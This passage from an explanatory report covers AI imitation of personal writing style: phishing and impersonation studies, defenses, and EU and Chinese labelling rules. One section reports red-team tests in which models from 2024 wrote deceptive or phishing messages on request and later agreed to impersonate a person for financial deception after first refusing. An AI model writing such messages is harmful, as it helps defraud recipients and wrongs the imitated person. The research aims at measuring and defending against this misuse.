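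Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built software that searched the web for information about each recipient and used a model to write an email based on it. 54% of recipients clicked the link, compared with 12% for an ordinary phishing email. Emails by human experts also reached 54%, and AI emails with some human help reached 56%. But the study divided only 101 people into four groups, so the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere between a third and three-quarters. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, so the equal click rates don't show that the model could match a person who tailors every message.

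Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, who knew a phishing exercise was coming. Models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote tailored emails to 3,310 of them, at about $0.03 each. About 10% of these employees clicked, compared with about 4% of those who received a generic email. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each tailored email got 24 clicks from 99 emails, or about 24%.

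The paper concludes that AI tailoring nearly triples the click rate, but this comparison is biased in favor of tailoring because only employees with public information online could receive tailored emails, while most generic emails went to employees without any. The table shows employees with and without public information separately.

| Email | No public information | A little | A medium amount | A lot |
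|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, AI-written | 3.2% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Generic, human-written | 4.0% | 3.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Tailored, AI-written | – | 12.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% |

Among employees with public information, the average click rate was about 10% for tailored emails, 7% for generic AI emails and 5% for generic human ones. Tailoring therefore seems to have multiplied clicks by about 1.5 to 2. This estimate is uncertain because each of these generic groups had only about 100 people and the generic emails were about other subjects. The supposed senders were all fictitious, so the emails had no known style to imitate.

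In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to measuring the effect of a familiar sender. They showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with varying amounts of detail about each worker's job. The workers knew that the emails were fake and chose what they would do with each one. When the model was given only the workplace, they chose to open the link 31.9% of the time. When it was also given their name, duties, a coworker and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. The figure was highest, at 47.3%, for emails in which a sender other than the coworker mentioned the coworker. But all of those emails came from the condition with the most detail, and none claimed to be from the coworker, so the study can't isolate the effect of a familiar sender.

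Some workers did comment on style. One trusted an email because it was as casual as people in their office usually are, while others distrusted flattery and stock phrases. An email in the wrong style evidently loses some credibility, which is a reason to expect that imitating the sender's style would help a fraudster.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), models wrote phishing emails in the recipient's own style, taken from Instagram posts. People in a user study found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails. This isn't evidence about imitating a friend or colleague, because the emails were meant to sound like the recipient.

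### The argument that imitation is a new risk

Iofinova and colleagues, who produced Jeff's loan request, argue that imitation of the sender deserves attention of its own. Their argument makes five claims:

1. Imitating a person's writing is cheap.
2. It requires little of that person's text.
3. Recipients find the result convincing.
4. Methods for detecting AI text tend to miss it.
5. Neither the safeguards in current models nor the law does much to prevent it.

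Imitating a known person's style takes little money or time. A free cloud service is enough to train the model, and a good laptop can then generate a 200-word email in about 20 seconds. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) imitated people's chat messages with less than $5 of computing.

*Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) measured how much text an imitation needs. The earlier figure of about 75 emails comes from this study and is based on word overlap with the person's real emails. Overlap is a poor measure of style here, since models trained on other people's emails scored just as high. Presumably they did so because they followed the same instructions about what to write. A second measure, which compares the overall distribution of real and generated text, distinguished between people. On that measure, 25 emails achieved about 85% of the full result, with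 slower gains after that. A few dozen emails therefore seem to capture much of a person's manner, at least by this measure. The classifier that Liu, Diddee and Ippolito used on literary imitations needed far more text before it recognized the author.

Many people could obtain that much text. Anyone who has corresponded with a person may have enough, and Iofinova and colleagues point out that leaks such as the Sony Pictures hack have exposed much private correspondence.

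The claim that AI detectors miss stylistic imitations holds up fairly well for fine-tuned models, since Pangram missed nearly all of a small set of literary imitations from such models. Zeng and Nini found that authorship verification withstands imitation by prompted models, but nobody appears to have tested it against models fine-tuned on a specific author's writing.

Iofinova and colleagues tested the safeguards of five models from 2024 with four requests each. Two requests were for messages that could damage someone's relationships, such as a false confession, and two were for messages that could direct friends or relatives to a fraudulent website. Sixteen of the 20 attempts succeeded immediately, and ChatGPT complied with one more after asking for confirmation. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted much. It didn't comply with two requests, and it recognized a third as phishing but still wrote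 a version that asked for a bank transfer.

This test is weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers. None of the requests was for a particular person's style, and people have honest reasons to resign angrily or ask a friend for a loan, so a model that refused all such requests would frustrate many ordinary users. In more relevant tests by Shi and colleagues, every model eventually agreed to pose as a specific person in a scenario involving financial deception, although many had refused when asked directly.

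Iofinova and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act defines deepfakes as images, audio or video, and that a California law on digital replicas protects a person's voice and likeness but not their writing style.

### How often acquaintances accept an imitation

Part of the evidence that recipients find imitations convincing comes from a very small experiment in *Panza*. People who knew the authors judged 20 emails each, knowing that a computer had written some of them. They marked an email as suspicious if they thought a bot had probably written it, and as credible if it sounded like the author.

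| Source of the emails | Judged suspicious, of 25 |
|---|---|
| The real author | 6 (24%) |
| Model trained on 80% of the author's emails | 7 (28%) |
| Model trained on 75 of the author's emails | 8 (32%) |
| Llama-3-8B without the training | 16 (64%) |

The judges therefore accepted 17 of the 25 emails from models trained on 75 emails, so more than half passed as genuine, as stated earlier. With only 25 emails judged, the true share that such judges would find suspicious could plausibly be from 15% to 54%. The paper also describes three pairs of authors and judges but reports results for five authors. The experiment supports the idea that training makes emails more credible to an acquaintance, but it can't show that they are as credible as real ones.

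A second experiment in *Panza* isolates style better, because four models answered the same prompts. Two were trained on emails from people the judges knew, one was trained on Jeff's emails, and one was an ordinary Llama model. The judges identified emails in their acquaintances' styles about 64% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When they were wrong, they usually mistook one acquaintance for the other.

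Shi and colleagues ran a larger test in which 114 people each held three-minute text conversations with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person. The table shows how often participants believed they were talking to the real person.

| Conversation partner | Accepted as the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a sample of the person's messages | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a sample of the person's messages | 25% |
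| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the full message history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

All the models in the table could also look up facts from the person's past messages. Without that ability, the best fine-tuned model still passed 42% of the time, so its success came mostly from its training, not the stored facts. Participants who rarely texted the person had trouble even when they were close friends or siblings. The prompted and fine-tuned models were different, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

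Prompting did somewhat better in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), where Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated one of the researchers using ten years of messages. Friends chatted with the model and the real person at the same time, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. Guessing would average 10, so the result is consistent with anything from near-random choices to fairly good recognition. When friends picked the wrong one or had doubts, they often discussed style, and several noticed that the model overused the person's emojis and favorite phrases.

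The researchers also had people imitate one another without AI. Players who knew both participants identified the right one in only 56.7% of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than chance. An earlier study, *Scaling and Effectiveness of Email Masquerade Attacks* (Baki, Verma and colleagues, 2017), used much simpler text generation to produce emails in another person's name, and participants did no better than random guessing. Readers' sense of style was evidently a weak defense before modern language models.

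None of these experiments measured whether an imitation makes a fraudulent request more likely to succeed. A direct test would send people the same request from the same address, once in the supposed sender's style and once in an assistant's usual style, and count how many complied with each version. This would require deceiving people in the name of someone they know. Francia and colleagues chose a survey over a field experiment partly to avoid putting workers and their coworkers at risk in this way.

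### Objections to the argument

The missing experiment is most needed to test the objection that phishing is already a problem and imitation doesn't make it worse. Iofinova and colleagues agree that researchers still need to measure the effect, but they consider the threat credible enough to act on now. They add that the imitated person is a second victim, with little legal recourse, and that several of their proposed safeguards would also help against ordinary phishing.

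The objection is strong. A researcher posing as an invented sender persuaded almost a quarter of recipients to click, even though they had been warned, and many people can't reliably recognize a friend's writing. If recipients rarely check style, a better imitation may add little. It could matter more when a supposed friend makes an unusual request, because the recipient then has a reason to look closely. The judges in *Panza*, who were looking closely, found the untrained model's emails suspicious twice as often as emails from models trained on 75 emails.

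Other critics would rely on cryptography, such as digital signatures that prove which account or device sent a message. Iofinova and colleagues support this but expect adoption to remain slow. They also note that an acquaintance with access to the victim's phone or computer could send a false message with a valid signature.

Iofinova and colleagues argue that nobody can restrict the open models already in circulation, in reply to people who see imitation as an ordinary downside of scientific progress and expect defenses to adapt in time. Their answer to those who think researchers should leave such risks to others is that researchers can often see a danger before the public does, and that companies now do much of the work of building and distributing models.

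Under one proposal, distributors would carry download restrictions over to modified copies of a model and mark each copy so that an unauthorized one can be traced. Developers would also train models to refuse harmful requests more often. These measures would mostly affect future models.

### Reported losses

IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, put losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025. In this kind of fraud, criminals pose as an executive, colleague or supplier, often to redirect a payment. Impersonation of government officials cost victims another $797.9 million. Both figures cover fraud with and without AI.

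The 2025 report was also the first to count AI-related fraud separately. It listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to FOX 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of this to investment scams. Business email compromise involving AI-generated emails or cloned voices cost just over $30 million, about 1% of all losses from business email compromise.

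The FBI warns that the AI figures may be too low, since victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* describes criminals who use chatbots to reproduce the tone and vocabulary of a company's leaders, but the $30 million combines emails with cloned voices, without counting separately the emails that imitated a particular person's style. Well-documented cases, such as Jamie Starbuck's emails in his wife's name, show that style imitation can deceive a victim's family for years, but Starbuck wrote those emails himself.

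### Defenses that don't depend on style

AI authorship is weak evidence that an email is fraudulent, because honest people use AI too. Suppose one email in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector flags 90% of fraudulent emails and, because many employees use writing assistants, 30% of honest ones. A flag then raises the chance of fraud from 0.1% to only about 0.3%. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, calls the search for AI authorship "a red herring" and looks for signs of malicious intent instead. This calculation supports the company's view, although the company has a commercial interest in it.

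Language models can help to judge intent. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%. Ordinary filters may miss tailored messages. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. A personal request such as Jeff's is even harder to judge, because a real friend might send the same words.

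Sender authentication avoids these problems by checking where a message came from. Email servers can verify that the domain in the address authorized the message, however well the text imitates someone. This doesn't stop a fraudster from using a similar-looking address or a familiar display name. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a defense for such cases that checks the sender's claimed identity instead of the writing style.

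Authentication fails when a fraudster takes over the real account, which also provides old conversations to continue and perhaps an archive large enough to train a model. Style comparison is one of the few automatic checks on the text that might still help. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (Dube, 2025) proposes a small classifier for each employee that checks whether new emails match that person's writing. Dube tested two kinds of classifier on Enron emails and on fakes written by people and language models, and concluded that they would be practical to add to existing email security systems.

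False alarms could still make such a system hard to use. If 1,000 employees each send 30 emails a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1%, it produces 300 false alarms a day. A flag would be more useful as a reason to confirm a payment request than as a reason to block an email. Software can also look for sudden changes in an account's style, which *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes as a way to find social media accounts that someone has sold or automated. But an honest user who starts using an assistant could cause a similar change, while a model trained on the account's old messages might change the style very little.

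Confirming a request through a second channel works even when the account is compromised and the style is perfect. Drew could call Jeff on a number Drew already had. Replying to the email wouldn't help, because whoever controls the account would receive the reply, and a number given in the email might belong to the fraudster. Calling Jeff also offers some protection against cloned voices, since the fraudster would have to control Jeff's phone as well.

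Asking the sender a question is less reliable. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study consistently exposed the models by asking about current events or where the person was, but a model with web access can now answer many questions about the news. A question about a shared memory is harder for a model to answer. Wellyanto and colleagues banned questions such as what someone had given a friend for a birthday, because they would have made the game too easy. But a fraudster with years of stolen messages might find the answer in them.

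Some people will respond to a convincing message without checking it. Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what one compromised account can access and requiring a second form of login for important services. A company can similarly protect payments by having a second person approve any change to a supplier's bank details.

### False statements outside email

Iofinova and colleagues also worry about impersonation for revenge or bullying rather than money, in which someone sends a rude resignation or a false confession in the victim's name. The forger may know the victim well, have many of their messages and need to deceive only one employer or friend. Text in the victim's style could also be the script for a cloned voice or a fake video, making the wording more believable.

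Forgers have attributed texts to other people for centuries, and Gupta and Ishihara mention medieval political forgeries and literary hoaxes. A supposedly leaked memo or a screenshot of a private message may reach the public without a sender's address to authenticate. The person named can deny writing it, but someone who did write it would have the same reason to deny it.

Readers can check whether the statement appears on the person's official site or account, and journalists can ask where the document came from and request the original file. But the lack of an official copy proves little about a private message, and a hijacked account can publish a false statement.

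Style may then become part of the evidence. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) concludes that style still has forensic value, partly because models have struggled to reproduce the less obvious habits of everyday writers. But the review warns against treating a person's style as a fixed signature. If an imitation could match that style, an examiner would again need evidence from outside the text, such as the original message on the recipient's phone.

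## What disclosure and labelling rules can rely on

Disclosure rules require someone who knows how a text was produced to tell others, so that nobody has to work it out from the text. The company that provides an AI system may have to mark its output, a publisher may have to tell readers that a machine wrote an article, and a writer may have to tell a school, journal or client that they used AI.

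If a provider marks its AI-written text, the mark can survive personalization. A European publisher can often avoid the duty to tell readers that a text is AI-written by having a person review it, whatever its style. The writer's duty to disclose AI use is the hardest to enforce, because an institution that doubts a writer can often check only with a detector.

### Marking by the provider

The first two duties appear in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Its second paragraph requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given its cost and the state of the art.

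Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of a new system. A firm that fine-tunes an open model on its chief executive's letters and puts it into service under its own name would therefore have to add a watermark, even if the original developer never did. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

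Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or of changes that don't substantially alter the user's input. The guidelines give grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing as examples. Editing stops being standard when it materially changes the text in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Style-transfer rewriting changes the style by definition, so it seems to need a mark. But the guidelines' example of rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning", so there is some doubt about whether a rewrite that changes only the style needs one.

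Translation is on the exempt list, but translations by Claude contain Claude's watermark throughout. A watermark test can therefore be positive for a text that the law didn't require anyone to mark.

The rule on rewriting also affects humanizers. A tool that substantially rewords text is itself a generative system, so its provider would have to mark the output as AI-generated, which is what most customers pay to avoid. Authorities could in principle act against a company that sells such a tool in Europe without marking its output, but they could do much less about a private person running a rewriting model at home.

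### What the Code of Practice requires for text

Providers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission has assessed as adequate. Under the code, text in a container, such as a PDF, a Word document or a web page, needs both a watermark and digitally signed metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the text. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata and needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Copying a paragraph out of a Word document leaves the metadata behind, so the watermark is often the only mark left in the copied text.

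Providers must also offer a free way to detect their marks. For free-form text, they may restrict access to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, because the results can mislead. Drew would therefore have no right to run the test on an email from Jeff.

The Code sets no minimum detection rate. It lists paraphrasing and repeated translation among the typical changes a mark should withstand, but again only as far as is technically feasible. This qualification matters for text because a provider whose watermark weakened as much under paraphrasing as those in te Lintelo and colleagues' study could plausibly argue that nothing better was available.

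Detectors such as Pangram, which work on unmarked text, are optional under the Code. Its drafters judged in June 2026 that this kind of detection was not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. That judgment is debatable for ordinary AI text, which Pangram seems to detect more reliably than OpenAI's watermark test does. It is easier to defend for text from a model fine-tuned on one author.

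Providers may also log their output so that someone can later check whether a text came from their system. This is close to the retrieval defense that Krishna and colleagues proposed. Under the Code, logging can supplement a mark but not replace it, and users must have control over what the provider logs and for how long.

### Signatories and dates

The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organizations that had signed the code by November 18, 2026. The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The section for organizations that publish AI content had 219, including Lithuanian and Greek news sites, the National Bank of Romania and many advertising agencies. The list doesn't include DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models anyone can download and fine-tune, or the humanizer companies Undetectable AI and StealthGPT. The Act also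 applies to companies that haven't signed, but they have to prove their compliance in some other way.

Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave generative systems already on the market until December 2 to add marks. That period has ended, so the marking duty now applies to both old and new systems. The duty to tell readers was not delayed (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026).

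By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark tests work together. They can let one tool send a text to every company's test, add a public signal that shows which test to use, run a shared service, or use a comparable method. People would then not have to try each company's test in turn, though this wouldn't help with unmarked text.

Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them.

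### Telling readers

Deployers, the Act's term for organizations or professionals that use an AI system, must tell readers when text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly to include politics, public health, consumer safety and economic or cultural developments that merit debate. The duty doesn't cover novels or ordinary product descriptions, or private correspondence, because it isn't published.

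According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people who use AI for purely personal purposes aren't deployers, but those who regularly earn money from the activity are. So a hobbyist's blog about local politics would need no label, while a paid newsletter on the same subject might.

The largest exception is for text that a person has reviewed and for which a person or organization holds editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, nor is a review by another AI system. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy for the public to find.

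Because of this exception, even a perfect detector couldn't show that a publisher had broken the rule. The same unlabelled AI-written article is lawful if an editor checked it properly and unlawful if nobody did. The publisher's duty is the same whether the model wrote in its default style or imitated an author's, though imitation makes readers less likely to become suspicious and complain.

Records of the review would settle the question, but the Code doesn't require them for each text. Established media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a policy that names the responsible person and describes the staff and procedures for review, but Bontcheva and colleagues explicitly don't ask them to document individual reviews. This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork and helps protect journalists' sources, but a regulator may find a sound policy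 and no evidence of whether anyone followed it on a given day.

### Rules in China and California

China's rules cover text and have no comparable exception for editorial review. Under its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, chatbots and writing tools must put a visible notice at the beginning, end or middle of the text, or next to it in the interface. Files must also contain metadata about their AI origin. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A user can ask for text without the visible notice, but the service must first explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a log for at least six months.

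Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a Chinese platform has to declare it. The platform must check the post for metadata and label it as AI-generated if it finds any. If there is no metadata but the user has declared the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content. This last category gives automated detection an official role, though the consequence is a label and not a penalty. Personalization would weaken this category the most, because text from a privately fine-tuned model, pasted in without metadata or a declaration, may contain no traces that the platform recognizes.

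California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users must embed a hidden disclosure in this content and offer a free detection tool. These duties were delayed and took effect on August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50. If such a system read an executive's AI-written newsletter aloud in a cloned voice, the Act would require a disclosure in the recording but not in the written version.

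### A newsletter in the executive's own style

Suppose the chief executive of a listed European energy company sends a monthly newsletter to 20,000 subscribers. The company fine-tunes an open model on ten years of the executive's letters and runs the model on its own computers. Each month the model drafts 900 words on energy prices and policy. The executive reads the draft, changes two sentences and approves it for publication under the executive's name.

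The company is a provider because it modified the model and put it into service under its own name, and a deployer because it uses the model professionally. The executive acts for the company and has no separate duty. As provider, the company has to watermark the draft, which is well above 200 tokens, and supply a way to detect the watermark. If the system exports a finished web page or PDF, a company following the Code would also add signed metadata.

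Whether the company must tell subscribers that AI wrote the newsletter depends on what the executive did in the ten minutes spent on the draft. Energy policy is a matter of public interest, and with 20,000 subscribers the newsletter probably counts as published. If the executive checked the figures and considered whether the claims were sound, and the company accepts editorial responsibility, the newsletter needs no label. If the executive only skimmed it for tone, the company has to disclose that AI wrote it. The guidelines don't seem to require a reviewer other than the person whose name is on the text. An issue that only advertised the company's tariffs would generally need no label, regardless of how the executive reviewed it.

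The table shows what an outsider or a regulator could learn from each available check.

| Check | What it could show |
|---|---|
| AI detector | Probably nothing, since text from fine-tuned models usually passes |
| Comparison with the executive's old letters | A likely match, whichever of the two wrote it |
| The company's watermark test | That the model wrote or processed the text |
| The company's review policy | That a procedure exists |
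| Drafts, messages and system logs | Whether anyone examined this issue, if the company kept them |

The watermark test helps only if the company complied with the marking rule. Even then, a careful executive who wrote all 900 words and had the model rework the style might get the same result.

So a complaint from a subscriber would have to lead to an inspection of the company's records. That is feasible for a listed company with a compliance department, but much less realistic for a consultant who writes a paid newsletter alone and could delete the drafts.

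Article 50 doesn't require disclosure that the newsletter imitates the executive's style. The marking rule concerns how content is made and, according to the guidelines, not who makes it. Some subscribers would presumably care more about the imitation than about the software, just as some readers care whether a politician wrote their own memoir. The Act has never required a label for the work of a human ghostwriter.

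### How institutions use detectors

Students, researchers and freelance writers mostly have to disclose AI use because an institution's rules or a contract require it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, for example, asks journals to require authors to disclose any use of AI when they submit a paper. Compliance seems to be poor. The American Association for Cancer Research reported in 2025 that Pangram had found AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024, and that fewer than a quarter of the authors had disclosed using AI, although the journals required it. Estimating how common AI text is across thousands of papers is a fairly safe use of a detector, since a few errors hardly change the result.

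Judging individuals is riskier. In 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, after calculating that a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers it submitted to Turnitin in a year. The best detectors have improved since then. Desai and colleagues' test of Pangram implies a false-positive rate of at most 0.03%. At that rate, 75,000 papers would still produce up to about 23 false flags, provided that student papers resemble the texts in the test.

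Editors face a similar choice with less time to make it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that monthly submissions to the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* rose from about 1,100 in 2021 to twice that in February 2023, when the magazine temporarily stopped accepting them. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He thinks editors should reject submissions they suspect are AI-written without accusing the writer.

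The same report describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as AI-written. McGraw says no AI was involved and believes the result cost her the job, while the client says the decision was based on experience and fit. As in most such disputes, outsiders can't establish whether AI was involved, because one writer's style can mislead several detectors at once.

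McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to look human. Detection harms honest writers in this way even when nobody accuses them. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warned in May 2026 that detectors were creating an atmosphere like that of "witch hunts".

Likelihood-based detectors can mistake a published author's work for AI output if a model has memorized the text. According to NPR, this could explain why a detector in late 2022 classified a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

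### Lightly edited text

Many rules allow help with grammar but forbid generated text, so an institution needs to know how much a model contributed. Detectors can be very bad at judging this. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, took 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier and had ten language models polish them to different degrees. Originality.ai flagged 8% of the untouched articles as AI-written. It flagged 88% after Mistral or Gemma-3 polished them at the lightest setting, which asked for changes to about 10% of the text.

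Whether these are false positives depends on whether the detector is meant to find any text a model has changed or only text a model wrote. People had written these articles, and most of the wording should still have been theirs after the model's changes. The effect was smaller for another detector in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, which was asked a plain question about each text. It flagged 16% of the original articles and 35% of those that Mistral had lightly polished. Detectors may also do better in English, where they have had more training data.

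Karr and colleagues found a similar pattern in English in 2026, when Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that Gemini had only polished. NPR also cites a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram, the most accurate, recognized AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI text, and in 37 of 40 AI texts that a person had rewritten. It did very well at detecting whether AI was used, but that doesn't help a university decide whether a student who used AI stayed within the rules.

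### Evidence for a conversation or grounds for a penalty

A good detector is still useful because it costs little, takes seconds and catches nearly all unedited AI text, which is probably what most people who break the rules submit. An editor with 2,000 manuscripts can use it to choose which ones to read more skeptically, and a teacher can use it as a reason to ask how a student worked. If a flag first leads to a conversation, a false flag causes an honest writer some worry and lost time. Ignoring detectors altogether also harms people, such as students who did the work themselves and compete for grades with those who didn't.

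The case against punishing someone on a detector's flag alone is stronger. The accused can't inspect the reasons for the verdict or easily prove they didn't use AI, and the lowest error rates were measured on texts that may not resemble theirs. A flag also doesn't show whether AI was used for permitted editing or forbidden generation.

Personalization also makes enforcement unfair among offenders. Suppose 100 people break a rule, 90 by pasting in an assistant's plain text and 10 by using a model trained on their own writing. At the detection rates from earlier sections, Pangram would catch about 87 of the first group and probably none of the second. Harsher penalties would give people more reason to use a personalized model, and every honest writer would still risk being falsely flagged.

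A careful institution would limit how often its detector flags honest writers, as Jabarian and Imas propose, and would still look for other evidence before imposing a penalty.

### Evidence from outside the text

Drafting records are the most direct alternative. A document's version history can show hours of typing, deletions and reordering, and this evidence doesn't depend on whether the final style resembles an assistant's or the writer's own. But a person can retype AI text, and software could imitate the pauses and corrections of typing. An essay pasted in all at once may still be the writer's own work, since many people draft in another program, dictate or write on paper.

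Such records are also intrusive. They can reveal when a writer works, which sentences they decided against and, if the writer is a journalist, who their sources are. Letting writers offer their records voluntarily reduces the intrusion, but won't remove it if teachers begin to treat a missing history as a sign of guilt. One compromise is for writers to keep the records themselves and show them only in a dispute.

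Oral questioning tests whether a person understands and can defend the work. Personalization doesn't help the student in a live conversation, at least if no assistant is listening in. The main drawback is time, since 15 minutes with each of 120 students takes 30 hours. Nervous students and those speaking a second language may also do worse than their work deserves. A student who planned an essay, had a model write it and studied the result could pass, so the method is better suited to courses that assess understanding than to courses that teach writing. It is little use to a magazine with thousands of anonymous submissions.

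Under signed authorship, a person vouches for the text with either an ordinary declaration or a cryptographic signature, which also shows that nobody has changed the text since. Signing takes honest writers almost no effort and makes lies easier to punish. But a signature shows who accepts responsibility for the text, not who chose the words, so a chief executive could truthfully sign a newsletter without having written any of it. If publishers began to demand verified signatures, whistleblowers and pseudonymous writers would lose some of their protection.

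Liability for deception hardly depends on whether AI was used. A court would ask whether someone misled another person and caused harm, which covers a human forger like Jamie Starbuck as well as someone who uses a fine-tuned model. The EU's labeling rules leave such laws in place, and an AI label doesn't make fraud or misleading advertising lawful. Honest writers who use AI face little risk from this approach as long as the law requires deception about something that matters. A vaguer standard could expose ghostwriters and parodists to liability.

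Liability, however, usually comes after the damage, and only if someone can identify the culprit. If Drew sends the money, the forger has committed fraud whether or not a machine wrote the email. The police don't need a detector to prove the fraud, but they do need to find out who received the payment.
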